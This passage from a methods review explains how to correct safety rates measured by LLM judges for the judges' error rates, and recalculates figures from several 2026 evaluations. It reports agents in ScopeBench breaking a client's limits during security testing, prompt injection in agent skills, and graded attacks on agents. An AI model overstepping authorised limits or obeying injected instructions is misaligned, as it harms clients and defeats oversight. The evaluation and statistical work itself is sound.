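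Brom compares the scan with the fixed sequence to prove when the scan is safe. The two choose the same threshold if the thresholds that meet the target form an unbroken run from the strictest down. If one threshold fails and a more permissive one passes, the fixed sequence stops at the failure, but the scan continues and keeps the later threshold. When the scan uses the same bound as Learn then Test, the probability of a broken promise is at most 5% plus the probability that the two procedures disagree. In three of the cases that Brom examined, disagreement came with a large jump in the number of accepted answers, and the scan broke the promise in 17% to 98% of the samples where the procedures disagreed.

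A developer can run both procedures on the calibration labels and see whether they agree. They always agree for the miss rate, because raising the threshold can never reduce misses. They may disagree for accuracy among accepted answers, which can go up or down as the threshold rises.

Brom took the candidate thresholds from the calibration data, so even the guarantee for Learn then Test was only approximate. Thresholds that worked in the audit also sometimes failed on new data. On about 3,000 more items per language from the same benchmark, thresholds chosen by Learn then Test failed to meet the guarantee too often in two of six cases.

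### From error rates to the reported rate

To turn a limit on the miss rate into a limit on the violation rate, the developer divides the flagged rate by the judge's minimum catch rate. If a judge catches at least 90% of violations and flags 6% of responses, the true violation rate is at most 0.06/0.9, or 6.7%, before allowing for sampling error in the flagged rate. Proving that the judge has a low false positive rate doesn't reduce this limit. To subtract false alarms from the count, the developer has to show that the judge raises at least a certain number of them, whereas a quality test shows that it raises at most a certain number.

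The developer therefore needs an upper limit on the flagged rate and lower limits on the sensitivity and the false positive rate. In the running example, exact limits that each use a third of the 5% allowance put the true rate at no more than about 6.8%, as calculated earlier. If the developer had used the same labels to choose this judge's prompt from 20 written in advance, the 5% would be split across 60 limits, three for each prompt, leaving each with 0.083%. The upper limit on the true rate would then rise to about 8.1%.

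That limit holds for all 20 prompts at once, so it would remain valid even if the developer picked the prompt that gave the lowest safety rate. But it doesn't remove the bias from the estimate of 3.4%. Correcting that would still require a bootstrap or cross-validation.

### Searches that nobody can count

All of these guarantees require the developer to fix the judge's scores and the list of candidates before seeing the labels. Writing 20 prompts and then scoring them meets this condition, but revising one prompt 20 times on the same labels does not, because each version depends on the results of the last. With different labels, the developer would have written different prompts, so a valid correction has to cover all the prompts that could have resulted.

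This number can sometimes be calculated. Suppose an automatic procedure is told only whether each attempt beats the previous best. If its seventh improvement comes on the 50th attempt, the count described earlier gives about 14 million possible histories. Dividing the 5% by 14 million would allow four misses among the 300 violations, compared with 15 for a fixed list of 20. A person or an LLM assistant that reads each disagreement gets far more information from each round, so no useful count exists.

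The developer can still combine the two approaches by revising the prompt freely on a tuning set, freezing it, and using Learn then Test on the calibration set to choose only the threshold.

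## Whether measured error rates carry over to the reported population

Fresh labels show how a frozen judge performs on the calibration responses. The published rate describes other responses, which may come from a newer model, harder prompts or a later month. The methods described so far all assume that something stays the same between the two populations, but they differ in what that is.

Freezing the judge ensures only that the same function labels the calibration and reported sets. Error-rate correction, by the Rogan–Gladen formula or profile likelihood, also requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets, though the true violation rate may differ. Residual correction requires the average residual to be the same, which the developer can expect if the calibration responses are a random sample of the reported ones. Threshold guarantees require the calibration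 and reported items to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. For a limit on the miss rate, only the violations need to be exchangeable.

The table shows which methods stay valid after three kinds of change. If only the true rate changes, violations become more or less common, but the kinds of violation stay the same. If the mix changes, some type of response, such as long ones, becomes more common.

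| Method | True rate changes | Mix of responses changes | Judge makes new mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | Valid | Only if done type by type | Biased |
| Residual correction, old labels | Biased | Only if reweighted | Biased |
| Limit on the miss rate | Valid | Can fail | Can fail |
| Limit on violations among unflagged responses | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Residual correction, new random labels | Valid | Valid | Valid |

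Lee and colleagues claim that error-rate correction, unlike its competitors, remains unbiased under distribution shift if the probability of each verdict, given the true label, is the same in the calibration and test sets. They tested this by simulating a test set in which half the answers were correct and calibration sets in which 25% to 75% were. Error-rate correction stayed unbiased and PPI did not. But they gave the simulated judge the same error rates in both sets, so the simulation confirms the algebra and can't show how often the condition holds. They defend the condition by pointing out that evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both sets. This doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because sensitivity and specificity are averages over many kinds of response and can change when the mix of responses changes.

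### A small change in specificity

In the running example, a flagged rate of 6% and a specificity of 97% gave a corrected rate of 3.4%. If the specificity on the reported responses were 95%, the true rate would be 0.01/0.85, or 1.2%, and the published 3.4% would be nearly three times the true rate. If the specificity were 98%, the true rate would be 0.04/0.88, or 4.5%, and the published figure would be a quarter too low. Running the judge on more of these responses can't show which specificity is right, because it would flag 6% of them either way.

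Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive a formula for the bias that remains however large both sets are. It has the same form as the earlier formula for optimism, so overestimating specificity by two points causes the same bias whether the error comes from tuning or from a change of population.

Comparisons between models can also be wrong if the judge's specificity differs between them. When it is the same for both, an error in the specificity estimate mostly cancels. Suppose 4% of model A's responses and 3% of model B's are violations, and the judge's specificity is 97% on A's responses and 95% on B's. Correcting both models' rates with a specificity of 97% gives 4.0% for A and 5.2% for B, so the safer model looks worse.

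### How a frozen judge's error rates change

A judge's specificity can change when the mix of responses changes, even if it treats each kind of response as before. Suppose its specificity is 99% on short responses and 93% on long ones. If two thirds of the harmless calibration responses are short, its overall specificity is 97%. If a newer model writes longer responses and only a third of its harmless ones are short, the overall specificity is 95%.

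The length of the record does seem to matter for judges of web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges on AgentRewardBench, a benchmark with expert labels of whether each agent succeeded. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. When the analysts calibrated a judge on all the agents but one and used the result to correct the remaining agent's success rate, the corrected rates ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they note that length itself may not be the cause.

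*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measured one judge on two models' answers to the same exam questions. On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a Youden's J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

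The paper recommends checking whether J differs between models before sharing a calibration set, but passing the check does not guarantee that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the two models' accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. One reason the check can fail is that J stays the same when sensitivity rises by as much as specificity falls.

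Errors can also cluster at particular levels of severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded episodes of AI agents under attack from L0 (harmless) to L6 (a chain of escalating harmful actions). Three LLM judges graded 188 of these episodes, and a rule-based program supplied the reference grades. Overall agreement was high, at 0.92, where 1 is perfect. But all three judges graded every L6 episode as L4, the level for actions that affect other people. They also graded some L0 episodes as L4 because they mistook a harmless message to an outsider for part of the attack.

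The effect of these errors depends on which levels the developer counts. In a count of episodes at L4 or above, confusing L6 with L4 doesn't change the total, but the false alarms do, so the judges' specificity would depend on how often users ask the agent to contact outsiders. In a count of episodes at L5 or above, those false alarms wouldn't matter, but the judges would miss every escalating chain, so their sensitivity would depend on what share of the severe episodes were chains. The sample contained only three L6 episodes, however, so the evidence on that level is limited.

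Sometimes the error rates are measured on data from an earlier period than the reported population. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates how many scientific papers from 2023 to 2025 were LLM-generated. It measures the detector's false positive rate on papers from 2020 to 2022, before tools like ChatGPT were in use, which provides many reliable labels without manual annotation. If human authors have since picked up phrases typical of LLMs, the detector now produces more false positives and the corrected estimate is too high. The calculation also assumes a miss rate of zero, which makes the estimate too low if the detector misses any LLM-generated papers.

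### Errors in the human labels

The corrections also assume that the human labels are right. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Deciding whether a response breaks a written rule is presumably easier than judging a paper, but agreement between the two safety experts mentioned earlier was still only κ = 0.692.

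Suppose annotators wrongly mark 1% of harmless responses as violations. In a random sample with a true violation rate of 3.4%, they would label 4.4% of responses as violations. Residual correction would also give 4.4%, however many labels they supplied, and so would error-rate correction based on this sample. More than a fifth of the labelled violations would be harmless, so if the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the annotators', its sensitivity would appear to be 71% instead of 90%.

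If the same annotators labeled the example's calibration set of 100 violations and 200 harmless responses, they would mislabel only two responses. The measured sensitivity would be 88% and the corrected rate 3.5%. Label errors therefore make the measured sensitivity depend on how common violations are in the calibration set, so error-rate correction is no longer fully robust to changes in the true rate.

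A judge tuned on faulty labels may learn to repeat the annotators' mistakes. Its measured accuracy then rises, but the corrected rate is no closer to the true rate.

### Labelling a sample of the reported responses

The most dependable remedy is to have people label a random sample of the reported responses. Some developers may prefer to label only a few responses to check that the old calibration still works. Landesberg proposes such a check for each new model, which tests whether the calibrated scores are right on average. If they aren't, the evaluator recalibrates or makes no claim about the model's absolute level. Landesberg notes that calibration can fail even on identical prompts, because a new model answers them in a different style.

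A check on a small sample will often miss a change that matters. Suppose the specificity falls from 97% to 95% and the developer labels 300 new responses. Comparing the new specificity with the estimate from the original 200 harmless labels would show a significant difference only about one time in five. Detecting the drop 80% of the time would take about 1,500 harmless labels from each population. The developer would do better to use the 300 new labels for residual correction, which gives a valid estimate that has a standard error of about 0.6 points and doesn't depend on the old calibration set.

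Ameur and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with four agents. Correcting every agent with the same sensitivity and specificity produced errors of up to 24.5 points, even though the simulation supplied the exact calibration averages. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With residual correction based on a random human audit of each agent, the bias stayed below 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time. The data were partly synthetic and the simulation used no live LLM judge, so the size of the errors may not be typical.

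Developers who label responses in batches may want to stop once the interval looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 episodes. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to hold at all checks simultaneously, did so in 99.5%, but its final intervals were wider on average. The method also requires the audited model to stay the same throughout.

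Extra judges can replace human labels only if they make their mistakes independently, which is a strong assumption. Three yes-or-no judges can produce eight combinations of verdicts, which supply seven independent proportions. There are also seven unknowns: the true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Ameur and colleagues show that the verdicts determine all seven if the judges' mistakes are independent and every judge is better than chance. But LLM judges often share mistakes, especially if they are built on the same model. As this dependence grew in a simulation, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while the error of a 10% human audit stayed at or below 1.0.

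Calling one judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't solve the problem. The majority of three independent calls is right 97% of the time on responses where a single call is right 90% of the time, but 35% of the time where a single call is right 40% of the time. This widens the accuracy gap between easy and hard responses, so a change in their mix may cause more bias.

### Reweighting old labels

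If new labels are unavailable, the developer can adjust the old ones for a known difference between the populations. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group, and then combining the results. In the length example, this would give the right answer of 1.2% on average. But the standard error would rise from 1.4 points to about 2.5, because only about 67 of the 200 harmless labels would be for long responses, which now matter most.

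Dividing records into finer groups requires far more labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated agent records into 48 types by length, task and tool use. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the reported records belonged to types with at least five labels of each class. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the average error was still 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12% of the reported records kept the error at about 2 points.

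When some types of record have no calibration labels, the data give only a range for the overall rate. In one example, such records made up 20% of the total, and the success rate could lie between 44.5% and 64.5%. This is discouraging for a safety rate of a few percent, because if just 5% of responses belong to types with no calibration labels, the upper limit rises by five percentage points.

Residual correction can use weights instead of groups. Suppose the true rate is 1.2% for both short and long responses, and the average residual is about 0.9 points for short responses and 6.8 for long ones. The average residual across the calibration mix is 2.8 points, so plain PPI would lower the flagged rate from 6% to 3.2%. Halving the weight of each labelled short response and doubling the weight of each long one matches the reporting mix. The average residual is then 4.8 points, and the estimate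 is 1.2%, which equals the true rate.

Doubly robust estimation combines weights with a model that predicts the human label. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the estimate

θ = (average prediction on the reported items) + (weighted average of label − prediction on the labelled items).

If the weights are right, the second term removes the prediction model's average error, as in the length example. If the predictions are right on average for every type of response, the second term is close to zero whatever the weights are. The estimate is therefore valid if either the weighting model or the prediction model is good enough. The analyst cross-fits both models.

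Guerdan and colleagues designed the method to account for differences between human raters as well as between responses. For instance, paid raters may be younger than a product's users and may skip the most disturbing content. The method corrects for skipped items, whereas prediction-powered inference (PPI) assumes that labels are missing completely at random. Its prediction model also uses ratings from an LLM prompted to answer as a person of a given age or background. In synthetic and partly synthetic tests, the method's intervals remained valid under stronger sampling bias than those of competing methods, though not under arbitrarily strong bias.

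Doubly robust estimation still assumes that raters with the same recorded features would give the same ratings to responses with the same recorded features in both populations. This assumption is hard to meet when the old labels are for another model's responses. If the features were only length and the judge's verdict, the assumption would fail for a safer new model, because a smaller share of its flagged responses would be violations. Guerdan and colleagues capture more of the content by using text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of its meaning, but no method of this type can adjust for differences that the features leave out.

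### Adding a penalty for distance

Another response is to loosen the old guarantee according to how different the populations look. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) does this for companies that make DNA to order and want to catch requests for dangerous proteins. The classifier combines similarity to known toxins, hazard scores from five LLMs and the similarity of written descriptions. Conformal risk control sets its threshold to keep the expected miss rate at or below 5%.

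Hasan imitated an unfamiliar hazard by holding out one biological family of toxins at a time and calibrating the threshold on the others. The limit on the miss rate is then 5% plus the total variation distance between the calibration and test scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The estimated distances ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, so the limits ranged from 24% to 49%.

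The classifier missed none of the 138 toxins in the ten families. But each family had only 5 to 29 toxins, and catching all five in the smallest is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. Hasan also acknowledges that the estimated distance is a coarse approximation, not an upper bound on the distance the theory requires, so the limits of 24% to 49% are not strict guarantees. The estimate is also noisy for small samples. Hasan compared histograms with 50 bins, and the smallest test set had 15 proteins, so its histogram would differ from the calibration set's even without any shift. The estimated distance was largest for that test set and smallest for the largest one.

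The same penalty would be too large for most safety rates. If the distributions of harmless responses were only 0.02 apart, the example judge's specificity could be anywhere from 95% to 99%, and the true rate anywhere from 1.2% to 5.6%. At 0.19, the smallest distance in Hasan's study, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 6.7%.

### Making the classifier insensitive

A developer who knows that length affects the judge could revise the prompt until the judge's specificity is the same on short and long responses, so that the change in length would no longer bias the corrected rate. But insensitivity can hide an uncertainty without removing it, as Ghosh and colleagues warned about physics classifiers. Nachman urges particular caution when a single nuisance parameter represents many effects, as it often does for fragmentation, the process by which quarks and gluons turn into sprays of particles.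 A network insensitive to that parameter may still depend on other aspects of fragmentation, especially if it uses many detailed features.

An LLM judge's error rates may also fail to carry over to a new model, because the judge reads whole responses. If the new model writes longer answers, they might contain more warnings that describe the harm the model is declining to assist with. The judge might wrongly flag these answers as harmful, even if its prompt gave equal specificity across response lengths on older models.

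### Stating a range

When none of these remedies is available, the developer can state a plausible range for the specificity and report the true rate implied by each end. In the example, a range of 95% to 98% gives 1.2% to 4.5% before sampling error. The Gaussian constraint described earlier represents the same uncertainty without sharp cutoffs. Either way, the developer chooses the width by judgement and should justify it with evidence, such as how much the judge's specificity has varied between earlier models.

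It may be easier to report how far the error rates would have to move to change the conclusion. The estimate supports a claim that fewer than 5% of responses are violations as long as the specificity is below about 98.4%. A lower specificity only reduces the estimate, so the risk is that the judge raises fewer false alarms on the reported responses than on the calibration set. Errors in the sensitivity matter less, because with the specificity at 97%, the sensitivity would have to fall from 90% to 63% before the estimate reached 5%.

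## What published safety evaluations report, and how much correction changes them

Several studies from 2026 publish the counts behind their classifiers' measured errors, so readers can recalculate the reported rates and intervals. Correcting for these errors changes one headline rate by less than half a percentage point and cuts another by two thirds. Several of the intervals omit a source of error larger than the ones they include.

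### When false alarms and misses cancel

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, looked for security vulnerabilities in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. Their detector combines pattern-matching rules, open-source scanners and an LLM that makes the final decision. It flagged 8,126 of 31,132 skills, or 26.1%.

One study used separate samples to tune its vulnerability detector and to measure the detector's errors. The researchers used 500 skills to define 14 kinds of vulnerability and another 300 to tune the rules and thresholds. They then froze the rules and collected 200 more skills, which two researchers labelled without seeing the detector's output. The detector caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and cleared 129 of the 137 harmless ones. With these error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true rate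 of vulnerable skills of 26.5%.

The correction is small because this detector's misses and false alarms cancel when about 25% of skills are vulnerable. If the same detector flagged 10% of the skills in another marketplace, the corrected rate would be 5.4%.

Correction matters more for the paper's rarer categories, whose published rates come from raw counts. The detector flagged 0.7% of skills for prompt injection (instructions that manipulate the agent). Its reported precision and sensitivity for this category on the 200 labelled skills imply three or four false alarms among the 163 skills without prompt injection. That false alarm rate is about 2%, three times the flagged rate, so the formula would return a negative rate.

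The labelled sample also differed from the marketplace. Prompt injection appeared in 37 of the sample's 63 vulnerable skills, but in fewer than 3% of all the skills the detector flagged. Liu and colleagues state that they deliberately oversampled flagged skills, which distorts sensitivity and specificity. If selection depended only on the detector's verdict, a better estimate uses the share of vulnerable skills within each verdict. In the sample, 52 of the 60 flagged skills and 11 of the 140 unflagged skills were vulnerable. Applying these shares to the whole marketplace gives an estimate that 28.4% of its skills are vulnerable.

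The published interval for the corrected rate, 23.1% to 30.2%, is too narrow. It comes from the delta method, but that formula gives a margin of 5.0 points, or roughly 21.5% to 31.5%, when sensitivity is estimated from the 63 vulnerable skills and specificity from the 137 harmless ones. The formula gives the published margin of about 3.6 points if both are estimated from all 200 skills. The paper's margin for sensitivity, 5.3 points, also fits a sample of 200, whereas 63 skills give 9.4 points. The paper describes its range as also covering variation between the LLM's runs and prompts, but the range is just the delta-method interval, rounded.

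### Relabelling at random

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 language models to design toxin-like proteins. They counted an output as harmful if it passed three automatic checks: the model complied, the protein sequence looked biologically plausible, and a classifier predicted that the protein was toxic. The paper calls the result a computational screening signal because nobody tested the proteins in a laboratory.

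For the first stage, the researchers used an existing LLM judge trained to recognise refusals. They checked it on 200 responses labelled by two annotators. The judge recognised 87 of 94 refusals but also marked 13 of 106 compliant responses as refusals. To see how much these errors matter, they ran 10,000 simulations that randomly changed some of the judge's labels according to its error rates, and recalculated the harmful rate each time. The rates moved by at most 1.5 points, and the intervals were centred approximately on the observed rate.

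This simulation adds noise without correcting bias. The observed labels already contain the judge's mistakes, and changing labels at random adds more. Correcting the bias would usually move the centre of the interval.

GPT-5.2 had a harmful rate of 24.1%, and the judge marked 42.3% of its responses as refusals. If the judge wrongly discards 12.3% of compliant responses (13 of 106) as refusals, and those would have passed the later stages as often as the rest, the corrected rate is 24.1/0.877, or 27.5%. That is 3.4 points higher, more than twice the largest change in the simulations. Refusals that the judge misses barely affect the rate, because they rarely contain a protein sequence.

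The simulation's results also don't match its description. Turning an eighth of the compliant responses into refusals should have lowered Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 50.7% to about 45%, but the published interval is 49.2% to 51.9%. The researchers may have recentred the results or changed fewer labels.

The procedure as described also does not account for uncertainty in the error rates. Thirteen errors in 106 responses are consistent with a true error rate between 7% and 20%, which would put GPT-5.2's corrected rate at 26% to 30%.

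A single set of error rates can't be right for all 32 models, because ten of them had a refusal rate of 0.0%. If the judge had wrongly marked 12.3% of their compliant responses as refusals, their refusal rates would have been at least about 12%. DeepSeek-V3 is one of the ten, so its harmful rate of 24.4% needs no correction for discarded responses. Quan and colleagues compare it with GPT-5.2 to show that two models can be equally risky even if only one refuses. If the pooled error rate holds for GPT-5.2, it comes out about three points worse. The sampling error from 631 prompts is about as large, at ±3.4 points for each model.

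The intervals omit errors in the later stages too. The researchers set the plausibility thresholds using the benchmark's own 631 real toxins, and about 17% of real toxins fail them. The toxicity classifier caught 93.2% of known toxins and wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary proteins, but it also flagged 57% of random sequences with a toxin-like composition. The plausibility stage removed those sequences. When the researchers repeated the evaluation of ten of the models with another toxicity classifier, the harmful rates fell but the ranking barely changed, so the ranking deserves more trust than the rates.

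### Correcting for a judge that misses most cases

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measures how often 17 language models express authoritarian views. In one test, models respond in their own words to statements from psychological questionnaires. Three LLM judges read each response, and it counts as authoritarian only if all three say it is. On 200 labelled responses, this strict rule raised few false alarms but missed many authoritarian responses, with a false positive rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 38%.

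The paper corrects for this with the "adjusted count method", another name for the Rogan–Gladen formula. Youden's J is 0.35, so each point in the flagged rate adds almost three points to the corrected rate. The Russian model GigaChat has a corrected rate of 79.0%, which corresponds to a flagged rate of about 31%. Without correction, readers would think GigaChat gave authoritarian answers less than half as often as it probably did.

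The intervals account for the uncertainty that Quan and colleagues' simulation leaves out. In each bootstrap repetition, Einwiller and colleagues resample both the models' responses and the human-labelled ones, recalculate the error rates and repeat the correction. The resulting intervals are very wide. GigaChat's runs from 51.6% to 100%, and those for EuroLLM and Grok 4.1 Fast also reach 100%. If the judge's sensitivity were 30% instead of 38%, GigaChat's corrected rate would be slightly above 100%.

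Comparisons between models are more certain than these overlapping intervals suggest. Sensitivity appears only in the denominator of the formula, so an error in it multiplies every model's rate by the same factor and doesn't change the models' ranking. This assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity for every model's answers.

In another test, which used 1,000 realistic requests about political issues, the corrected rates were below 8%. The judge was a model fine-tuned on 80% of 296 annotated responses, which leaves about 59 for measuring its errors. A judge with no false positives on 59 harmless responses could still have a false positive rate of up to 5%, and bootstrapping those 59 responses would not reveal that uncertainty. For a model with a rate of 1% or 2%, false positives might explain the entire result.

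### Keeping the corrected rate out of the headline

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents stay within a client's limits when probing a computer system for weaknesses. In each of the 30 tasks, the agent has to find a secret code that it can reach only by breaking those limits, so submitting the code proves a violation. Across eight models and 1,440 runs, a program verified violations in 227 runs this way. An LLM judge then read the other 1,213 runs and flagged 331 of them.

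The researchers measured the judge's errors twice. They first used 100 runs labelled by five annotators, which had been available while they developed the judge. On these runs, the judge caught every violation but had a specificity of 65.4%. They then had one expert label 100 of the 1,213 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged half of these 100. The expert agreed with 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations among the unflagged runs. Weighting these results to match the full set gives a specificity of 90.5%.

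The judge did better on fresh labels than on those available during its development, the opposite of what optimism from tuning would produce. This is probably because the earlier set contained more disputed cases, since eight of the judge's nine false alarms on it were on runs that one or two annotators had also marked as violations. The correction depends heavily on which set is used. With the earlier set's specificity of 65.4%, the formula would have removed every violation the judge found for six of the eight models.

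With the second set, correction lowers the violation rate by 3.7 to 8.9 points, with the largest drop for the model with the fewest violations. This calculation assumes that the judge has the same specificity for every model. One could instead assume that 72% of its flags are correct for every model. The table compares the results under both assumptions for half of the models.

| Model | Verified by program (%) | With the judge's flags (%) | Corrected, same specificity (%) | Corrected, same precision (%) |
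|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4 | 13.3 | 4.4 | 10.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.4 | 24.4 | 16.5 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4 | 30.0 | 22.6 | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2 | 65.6 | 61.9 | 56.2 |

All 16 of the judge's flags for Trinity are false alarms under the first assumption, while about 12 are correct under the second. Fifty labelled flags spread over eight models are too few to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

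Caldwell and colleagues use the uncorrected rate as their main result and call the corrected one a sensitivity analysis. They are cautious about the correction because the judge's errors may vary with the task, the model or the length of the run, and because only one expert labelled the second set. The five annotators of the first set also all agreed on only 68 of 100 runs.

They also regard the uncorrected rate as conservative, because the judge's only observed errors were false alarms. That is probably right overall, since about 93 of the 331 flags would be false alarms, which is more than the number of violations the judge is likely to have missed. Finding no violations in a sample of 50 unflagged runs is compatible with up to about 51 misses among all 882 unflagged runs.

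The corrected intervals include uncertainty from the expert's labels, which widens them only a little, from about 24 points to 28 for Opus 4.8. Most of that width comes from having only 30 tasks, so adding tasks would narrow the interval more than labelling more runs would.

### The choice of what to count

The selection of tasks or posts can matter more than labelling errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of misleading posts on six platforms in four languages. People rather than an automated judge labelled the posts, but the statistical problem is the same. A junior fact-checker labelled about 3,000 posts in each language. A senior one independently labelled a fifth of them, and the two then settled their disagreements.

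For the remaining posts, the researchers simulated the label the pair would have agreed on, based on how often each kind of junior label had changed after discussion. This method corrects bias, unlike the random relabelling in the toxin study. The estimate for French rose from 17.5% to 19.7%.

The table shows the estimates for two languages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Uncertainty included | French (%) | Slovak (%) |
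|---|---|---|
| Sampling of posts | 17.5 (15.9–19.3) | 7.6 (6.5–8.8) |
| Junior fact-checker's errors | 19.7 (18.9–20.6) | 8.2 (7.7–8.7) |
| Choice of keywords and posts | 17.5 (13.9–21.2) | 8.4 (4.5–16.7) |
| All combined | 19.8 (16.7–23.1) | 8.9 (5.5–16.3) |

The intervals for the fact-checker's errors are the narrowest, partly because the simulation treats the measured error rates as exact, even though they came from only about 590 posts per language. The combined interval also treats them as exact, so it is somewhat too narrow.

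The choice of keywords had a larger effect. The researchers found most of the posts by searching for about 100 keywords per language, and a different list would have found different posts. Redrawing the keywords at random made the Slovak interval more than five times as wide. Facebook's interval hardly changed, but only because the researchers had recorded keywords just for TikTok, YouTube and X, so they could not measure the effect on Facebook. The intervals also exclude errors made by an LLM that helped remove irrelevant posts before labelling.

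The prompts in a safety evaluation have the same role as these keywords. If a developer generates 10,000 responses from 30 kinds of request, the interval should reflect the choice of those 30. Caldwell and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks instead of individual runs.

### High agreement on unbalanced labels

Some evaluations report only how often the judge agreed with human labels, which isn't enough to correct a rate. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) shows why in a pilot study of whether models can tell real instructions from quoted or embedded ones. Three models each answered 18 test items, giving 54 outputs. An LLM judge graded several aspects of each output, such as task completion and policy compliance, and agreed with the author's labels on 66.7% to 98.1% of outputs, depending on the aspect.

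Those figures are less impressive than they sound because 46 of the 54 outputs complied with policy, so a judge that always answered "compliant" would have been right 85% of the time. The judge's agreement was zero on the outputs that Reynolds had labelled as safety risks. It did no better on the 11 partial successes, even though it was given the expected behaviour for each item. In further tests with three judge models and two levels of information, no model identified more than two of the 11.

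If a judge catches none of the labelled violations, its measured sensitivity is zero and the Rogan–Gladen formula can't be used, even if its overall agreement with the labels is high. If there are very few violations, a judge may catch them all and still have low sensitivity. Suppose a set of 54 outputs contains two violations. A judge that flags nothing agrees with 96% of the labels, and a judge with a true sensitivity of only 22% would catch both 5% of the time.

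The 54 outputs also provide less evidence than 54 independent outputs would, because each item appears three times. After allowing for this repetition, Reynolds could not distinguish the judge on four of the six aspects from one that always gives the same answer. The labels were provisional and came from one person. Reynolds presents the pilot as a way to find faults in the test, not as a measurement of safety.

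### When correction changes the conclusion

Correction matters most when violations are rare, as they often are in developers' own figures. Anthropic reports a harmful rate of 3.66% for Claude Opus 5, plus or minus 0.16 points. If the classifier had a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate would be 3.0%, which is lower by about four times the published margin.

If 0.16 points is a 95% margin, it could include classifier error only if Anthropic knew the false positive rate at least that precisely. For a rate near 1%, that would take about 15,000 labelled harmless responses. The academic studies had far fewer labels, with 137 harmless skills in one and 106 compliant responses in another. That many labels can be enough to report a rate of 26% with a margin of five points. But for a true rate of 3% and a judge like the one in the running example, having only 137 harmless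 labels would give a margin of 3.2 points from uncertainty in the specificity alone.

Classifier error can also distort small differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports that serious flags halved. Suppose they fell from 0.8% to 0.4%. If false alarms made up 0.2 percentage points of each figure, the real rate would have fallen by two thirds, from 0.6% to 0.2%. If false alarms had instead fallen from 0.5 points to 0.1, the real rate would have stayed at 0.3%.

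Correction is less likely to overturn a large difference between models. In ScopeBench, Opus 4.8 kept within the limits more often than Sonnet 4.6, with a gap of 35.6 percentage points before correction. After correction, the gap is 39 points if the judge has the same specificity for both models, and 32 points if it has the same precision for both.
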